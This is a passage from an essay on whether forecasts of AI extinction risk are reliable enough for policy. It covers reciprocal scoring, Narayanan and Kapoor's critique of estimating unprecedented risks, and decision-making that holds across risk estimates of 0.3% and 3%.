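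The low estimates may be better, but there is a more ordinary explanation for the scores. Superforecasters and experts were equally good at predicting what experts would say, and superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years. Karger and colleagues also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how worried other people were, which would lower their scores whether or not they were right about the risk.

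Reciprocal scoring would probably be safer for the inputs to a risk estimate than for the total. An organiser could write a premise for which nobody has published a number, put the forecasters in separate teams, and collect their predictions before releasing any medians. Forecasters would then have to think about the premise to guess what others would say. A team that shared a sense of alarm or calm could still coordinate on that, though.

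### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any of these methods can make the estimates credible, mainly because forecasters have neither past cases nor a theory to work from. Scientists can estimate the risk of human extinction from an asteroid strike, which has never happened either, by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts using well-understood physics. A forecaster's track record can't make up for the missing cases and theory, they argue, because skill at forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting such a different event.

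They add that ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, telling the two apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

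Those numbers depend on asking mostly about events that aren't rare. If an analyst asked about 300 independent events, each with a true chance of one in a million, a forecaster who gave each a 1% chance should expect about three to happen. If the forecaster were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%, so researchers can catch people who habitually call remote risks 1%. To catch someone who says 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 such questions, and even that would test how the person uses small numbers rather than what they know about AI.

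The two also make a political argument that governments must justify restrictions that burden people, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, with reasons those people could accept. A probability that nobody can explain doesn't meet that standard. They don't object to forecasting extinction as research, and they accept that forecasts of AI milestones can inform policy.

One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions are unnecessary. This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't answer their view that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Someone who thinks governments owe people protection from disasters as well as freedom to act would put the burden elsewhere, and no forecast can settle where it belongs.

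In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger defends numerical estimates by arguing that officials who debate AI risk already rely on rough, unstated probabilities, and that written numbers at least let people see where they disagree. Beard, Rowe and Fox argue in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that governments and funders can't set priorities among dangers without some estimate of how likely each one is, and they recommend wider use of structured elicitation. They also caution that two research teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza and got answers more than seven orders of magnitude apart.

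Karger suggests testing any decision against both groups' figures, 0.3% and 3%. If the best choice is the same either way, nobody has to decide which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their reader would add that the policies should also hold up if the risk is high. When a decision changes somewhere between 0.3% and 3%, a forecaster who cares about the outcome has a strong reason to choose the total risk estimate first and work backwards, and a good record of forecasting AI benchmarks won't show whether they did.
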